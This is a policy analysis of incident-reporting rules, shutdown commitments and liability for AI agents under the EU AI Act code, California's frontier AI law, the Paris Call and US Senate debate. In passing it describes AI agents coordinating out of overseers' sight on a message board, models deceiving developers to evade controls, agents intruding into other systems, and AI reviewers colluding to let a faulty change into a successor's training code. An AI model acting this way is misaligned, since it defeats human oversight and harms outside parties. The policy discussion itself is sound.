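The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. It lists "colluding" with other AI systems as a tendency developers should consider when they assess risks, but it doesn't prescribe a particular test or safeguard for it. The code's deadlines for a first report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

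California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices align with the California law and the EU code.

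Both sets of rules mainly concern serious harm or danger, so they would probably not have required a report on the first message board in May, when agents were leaving notes on OpenAI's own server and had not yet harmed anyone outside the company. Overseers also can't report coordination they haven't noticed.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 comes closer to covering early warnings. Its text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), mentions sharing information on "AI control incidents" and on other signs that serious harm may follow. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help, and they set no deadline or penalty. Developers make a firmer commitment on shutdowns, promising mechanisms for stopping models under their control, including during training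 and internal use. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, and the Dutch version published the next day lists nine. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the agreement for lacking effective enforcement.

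Under OpenAI's own disclosure policy, any employee can propose making an incident public, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. The company says it also looks for incidents without waiting for employees to raise them. These practices could reveal incidents that the law doesn't cover, but OpenAI still decides what to publish. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control and to support independent assessments.

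American lawmakers are also considering who should pay for the damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Senator Josh Hawley's plan to make technology companies liable by law for attacks by their agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm said at the same hearing that existing laws may already provide some ways to hold companies responsible. The day before the hearing, a legal group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI said the case had no merit.

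Liability would give developers a financial reason to invest in the other safeguards, even if nobody knows which form of coordination to expect. It works best when a victim can identify the damage and trace it to a company, as Hugging Face eventually could. If two reviewers let a faulty change into a successor's training code, years might pass before anyone suffered a loss, and the victim would then have to trace it to a review that looked ordinary at the time.
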